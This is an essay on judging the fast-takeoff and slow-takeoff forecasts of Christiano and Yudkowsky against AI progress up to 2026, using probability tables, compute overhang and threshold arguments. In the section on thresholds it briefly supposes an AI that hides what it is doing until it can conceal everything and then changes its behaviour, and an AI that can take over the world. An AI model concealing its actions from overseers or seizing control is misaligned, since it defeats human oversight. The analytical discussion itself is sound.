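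### The economy before takeoff

Christiano's test from 2018 requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Nothing in the current figures suggests that the four-year doubling has begun. World output is growing at about its usual 3% a year. Axios reported that the economy of the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, output would take more than sixteen years to double. Part of the growth came from investment in building AI rather than from AI doing useful work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour worked was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is an ordinary increase.

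If takeoff is to end soon, little time is left for it to be gradual. The table shows how fast the world economy would have to grow after 2026 to pass the test, assuming it grows 3% a year until then.

| First year in which world output doubles | Growth needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 83% in 2027 |
| 2029 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| 2030 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| 2031 | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |

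Growth of 83% in 2027 is impossible unless superintelligence has already arrived, and even 19% would be higher than any global growth rate on record.

The test could still give a misleading pass. Suppose that superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 but needs years to build factories and robots. The world economy grows by 3% in 2026 and 2027, by 30% in 2028 and by 50% in 2029, and first doubles within a year in 2030. Output has already doubled from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029, so Christiano's prediction comes true. But all the unusual growth came after superintelligence, whereas he had expected weaker AI to transform the world first. Knowing when superintelligence arrived and how fast the economy grew up to that date would settle the question better than output alone.

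By that standard, if superintelligence arrived in 2027, gradualists would have been right that ability would increase through many intermediate models, each not much more capable than the last, but wrong about what the world would be like by then. AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and most people's work would have barely changed.

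## Whether one view can claim speed and concede smoothness

AI arrived sooner than most people expected, and it improved by small steps. A better test of the two views than judging the date and the path separately is how much probability each side gave beforehand to that combination. Judged separately, the results look like a draw, because the early arrival seems to suit fast-takeoff theorists and the small steps suit gradualists.

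Suppose "early" means that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers arrives before 2030, and "smooth" means that no model before then is far above the earlier trend. Two imaginary forecasters wrote down these probabilities in 2015.

| Outcome | Fast-takeoff forecaster | Gradualist |
|---|---|---|
| Early and smooth | 5% | 20% |
| Early and jumpy | 25% | 5% |
| Late and smooth | 10% | 65% |
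| Late and jumpy | 60% | 10% |

The fast-takeoff forecaster gave a 30% chance that AI would come early and the gradualist gave 25%, so early arrival alone favours the fast-takeoff forecaster by 1.2 to 1. But the fast-takeoff forecaster gave a 5% chance that it would come both early and smoothly, compared with the gradualist's 20%, so the two facts together favour the gradualist by 4 to 1.

Scoring speed and smoothness separately is misleading for two reasons. First, smoothness alone favours the gradualist by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, which far outweighs the small advantage from speed. Second, the chance of a smooth path can depend on the date. A gradualist could keep the same totals, 25% for early and 85% for smooth, but expect early AI to come mostly in jumps, giving 10% to early and smooth, 15% to early and jumpy, and 75% to late and smooth. The separate scores for speed and smoothness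 would not change, but the early, smooth outcome would favour the gradualist by only 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander told readers to "update a little towards Eliezer" if an AI won the Mathematical Olympiad bet. That was sensible advice about speed, and following it is a mistake only if readers don't also consider smoothness.

### How the date affects the path

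Christiano's claim that slower takeoff means faster progress compares two paths to the same end date, and Yudkowsky denies that the end date would be the same. Both can be right. If building superintelligence is equally hard on both paths, more help from weaker AI brings it sooner. But someone can accept this and, like the gradualist in the table, still think the task is so hard that superintelligence will arrive late.

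Most gradualists did expect a late date. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, suggests that this was partly an accident, since Christiano popularised the term “slow takeoff” and happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and longer timelines. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says a slower takeoff probably also means a later start, though she starts her fast and slow curves from the same year to make them easier to compare.

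In 2021, Yudkowsky also linked short timelines to a sudden takeoff. He told Christiano that if AI made the world economy grow by 10% in a year, he would feel fairly good about agreeing that Christiano's view was starting to come true, "not least because the timelines had been that long at all". He also thought that a world-ending AI with no trillion-dollar predecessor was especially likely if timelines were short.

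Daniel Kokotajlo used this connection to argue against slow takeoff as Christiano defines it. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Christiano's test requires world output to double over about 2025 to 2028, before it doubles in a single year around 2029. Growth should then have already been picking up when Kokotajlo wrote, around the time of the 2021 debate, but it wasn't. So either human-level AI was more than ten years away or takeoff would be fast. Kokotajlo thought Christiano and Cotra mostly responded by doubting the early date. He mostly doubted slow takeoff, because he found the case for it weaker than the case for short timelines.

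Christiano accepted much of this. He said that if AI came within ten years, takeoff would be very fast, with a median of perhaps a year, and there would be no time for large effects across the economy. But he didn't think the arguments justified even a 20% chance of AI that early, and he kept his probability of a fast takeoff at about 30%. Kokotajlo's was about 70%, or 85% using Christiano's definition.

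They could have reached such different figures while agreeing about how the date AI arrives affects the speed of takeoff. Suppose both give slow takeoff a 10% chance if AI comes early and an 80% chance if it comes late. Overall, someone who thinks an early date is 15% likely will give slow takeoff about a 70% chance, while someone who thinks an early date is 70% likely will give it 31%. If the first person becomes convinced that AI is coming early, they should also become much more confident that takeoff will be fast.

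Rob Bensinger, guessing how Yudkowsky would answer, argued that the four-year doubling was unlikely anyway because it depended on many conditions. AI would have to become good enough to double world output without leading to superintelligence within four years, businesses would have to use it widely, and regulators would have to allow that. If there are five such conditions, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is only about 17%.

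These arguments are about output rather than ability. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that AI could take over before economic growth accelerates at all. According to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, the same events may count as fast or slow even when measured by output, depending on how much AI research is worth compared with other intellectual work. Cotra notes that AI ability in her fast scenario would rise rapidly but smoothly throughout.

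The word "smooth" in the table hides a further disagreement. A fast-takeoff theorist who predicted that AI would come early and leave the economy little time to change can claim both points if the forecasts for 2027 come true, but that doesn't earn them credit for the small steps in which ability grew.

### Unused computing power

Sam Altman has argued nearly the opposite of Kokotajlo, that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case, although its two authors don't fully accept it. One reason it gives is that AI companies can coordinate more easily while only a handful are in the lead. Another is that there is plausibly less "compute overhang" (existing computing power that AI isn't yet using) now than there will be later. A large overhang lets a new method improve very quickly, because developers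 don't have to wait for more chips.

Suppose the world's stock of chips doubles every year, and each further gain in AI ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last. If developers find the right method when there are just enough chips to run it, the next gain is a little over three years away. If they find it ten years later, they have 1,024 times as many chips and can make three gains at once.

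The post agrees that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, and claims only that a slow takeoff is less likely after a long wait. A ban on large training runs could also create an overhang if chipmakers kept producing chips. One commenter replied that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, so companies can't simply choose a slow one.

The reason timelines are short also matters. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* identifies the largest overhang as room for more efficient software, rather than idle chips. In that model, if investment hasn't reached its maximum when takeoff begins, investing more makes takeoff significantly faster. So a company that spends heavily to bring AI forward may use up the overhang in chips but get through the software overhang much faster.

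Altman's argument and Kokotajlo's are more compatible than they look. If AI comes early, a shortage of chips can keep each gain in ability small, while the economy has no time to transform before AI arrives. The evidence from 2026 largely fits this pattern.

Yudkowsky can't easily use the overhang argument to explain why an early arrival was smooth. In 2008 he thought computers were already far more powerful than AI needed and that what was missing was theory. If so, the overhang already existed, and finding the right theory early would also have produced a jump.

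### One cause for two surprises

AI may have come early and smoothly for the same reason. If one general method gains many abilities as developers scale it up, they don't have to invent a new method for each ability, so broad competence comes early. But each increase in scale takes money and time, so competence also comes gradually.

Suppose AI has an 80% chance of arriving early and smoothly if scaling works, and only a 2% chance if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives scaling a 10% chance of working should give early-and-smooth 9.8%, with 8 percentage points coming from the possibility that scaling works. A forecaster who gives scaling a 40% chance should give early-and-smooth 33.2%. The second forecaster does better by a factor of 3.4, entirely because they had more confidence in scaling.

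This makes it hard for Yudkowsky to claim credit for speed while treating scaling as a side issue. He had doubted that developers could reach general AI by enlarging the same networks. If AI came early because of that method, he underestimated the method. He can fairly claim that general methods did better than Hanson expected, but he can't claim the same advantage over Christiano, who had also expected them to keep improving.

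But a gradualist who extended the trend correctly deserves more credit for the forecast than for understanding why the trend continued. Alexander describes an exchange in which Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly stayed on the existing trend in a standard test of text prediction. The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered that staying on the trend was exactly what had shocked people who dismissed scaling. In Gwern's view, progress consists of a series of methods that each take off and then level out, and the trend continues only if somebody finds the next one.

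Some people who believed in scaling expected a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo noticed that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had come out about a year apart, each clearly more capable than the last. He thought that if AI was still improving in steps that large when it reached the human range, it would cross the range quickly. He therefore expected AI early partly because of scaling, the method that did bring it early. Fast-takeoff theorists who reasoned as he did have a better claim to speed than Yudkowsky, but they still have to account for how long AI took to cross the human range.

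### Smooth until a threshold

The best defence of the fast-takeoff view is that progress is smooth up to a threshold and sudden after it. Yudkowsky described several possible thresholds in 2021: the AI that ends the world might be the first whose abilities really scale with computing power, the first to find the core of general intelligence, or the first whose self-improvements lead to ever more improvements.

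He also argued that a sudden event nearly always has gradual causes. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining. He guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. An AI's behaviour could change suddenly too. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because people would catch it. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason, so the small gain in ability from 95% to 100% completely changes what it does.

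Alexander illustrates the same idea with an AI whose error in predicting text starts at 100 and falls by one point a year. At 80 the AI is useless, and at 79 it can take over the world. The graph is smooth, but nobody could tell from it that 79 was the dangerous number.

The defence is consistent, but smooth progress is no evidence for it. Alexander writes that Christiano's and Yudkowsky's worlds "look the same until you are dead". Suppose two forecasters agree that an index of AI ability will double every year until it reaches 1,024. After that, one expects it to keep doubling every year, and the other expects it to double every week. Their forecasts are identical below 1,024, so no measurement in that range can favour one over the other.

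He still thinks believers in a threshold have more to prove. He imagines travelling a thousand miles across a gently sloping plateau and meeting three cliffs. At that rate, the chance of a cliff in the next mile is about 0.3%. Somebody who says the next mile holds the largest cliff yet needs a specific reason. Yudkowsky has one, since he thinks human evolution shows that a small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities. That is the right kind of argument for a threshold, but whether GPT-4 or Claude came early doesn't affect how convincing it is.

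The defence is also a problem if someone adopts it only after seeing smooth progress. The fast-takeoff forecaster in the table gave 25% to early and jumpy progress and 5% to early and smooth. If they now say they always expected smooth progress before the threshold, they are moving the 25% into the smooth row. That would raise their probability for what happened to 30%, against the gradualist's 20%, and turn a 4-to-1 defeat into a 1.5-to-1 victory without any new evidence. They can still come to believe in a threshold, but they have to start from the 5% they originally gave to early and smooth progress.

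Smooth progress since 2021 counts little against Yudkowsky, because he said that year that trends would probably continue until close to the end. When Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI was a big deal in ten years but there was still no AGI, Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised. He thought there might be self-driving cars, a much better Codex, and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions by then. But smooth progress does count against his older chart, which he has since conceded was wrong about how long AI would take to cross the human range.

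When AI passes a level of ability without a takeoff, we can also rule out that level as the threshold. Rising revenue rules out possible thresholds in a similar way in Christiano's argument.

The best chance to tell the two views apart will come when AI takes over most AI research. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how fast AI would be progressing at that point. Christiano expected AI to overtake people when it was contributing about as much as they were, which would make progress about twice as fast rather than thousands of times as fast. He suggested that research might double in speed again six months later, and again three months after that. If each wait kept being half as long as the last, the waits would add up to a year. His gradual takeoff therefore ends in an explosion too, but people would have months to see it coming. If crossing a threshold makes the same change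 happen in days or hours, Yudkowsky will have been right about the part of the forecast he cared about most.

### When a forecast earns credit

A forecast can earn credit when it comes true. An updated belief may be just as accurate, but it can't earn credit for evidence its holder had already seen. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports raising the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. If AI research is fully automated by then, the earlier forecast gets credit for 15% and the later one for nearly 30%, but the later one should be compared only with forecasts that other people made with the same evidence.

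The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected less help from AI with AI research before then. Within a year, evidence of such help led the group to shorten its timelines sharply. A reader who compares only *AI 2027* with the November 2026 update might conclude that the group had been right all along, so a fair assessment of its record should include the forecast in between.

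An argument can change people's forecasts without new data. After the 2021 debate, forecasters on Metaculus lowered their probability that Christiano's test would be met by about four percentage points, to 69%. In a small survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7. If takeoff is fast, the people who changed their minds can take credit for their new forecasts but not for their earlier ones.

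Gradualists who have shortened their timelines should meet the same standard. Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would follow if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano replied that if this meant AI transforming the solar system, rather than things merely feeling crazy, then his prediction would have been wrong, important assumptions behind it would have failed, and he wouldn't put much stock in it any more. An explosion in 2027 would be much closer to 2025 than to 2055. Christiano's current estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year may be reasonable, but it doesn't mean he predicted this in 2021. He can still take credit for expecting AI to become useful by small steps, because he said so in advance.

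While discussing Nvidia's shares, Christiano told Yudkowsky he was welcome to make an opposing prediction, but "no saying in retrospect that reality proved you right if you don't". By that rule, supporters of a view of takeoff can claim that AI progress has vindicated it only if they had an earlier forecast that gave the date and the path together a higher probability than their opponents did. Yudkowsky's published forecasts don't meet that standard for early, smooth progress. Christiano's meet it for the smooth path, but not for the early date.
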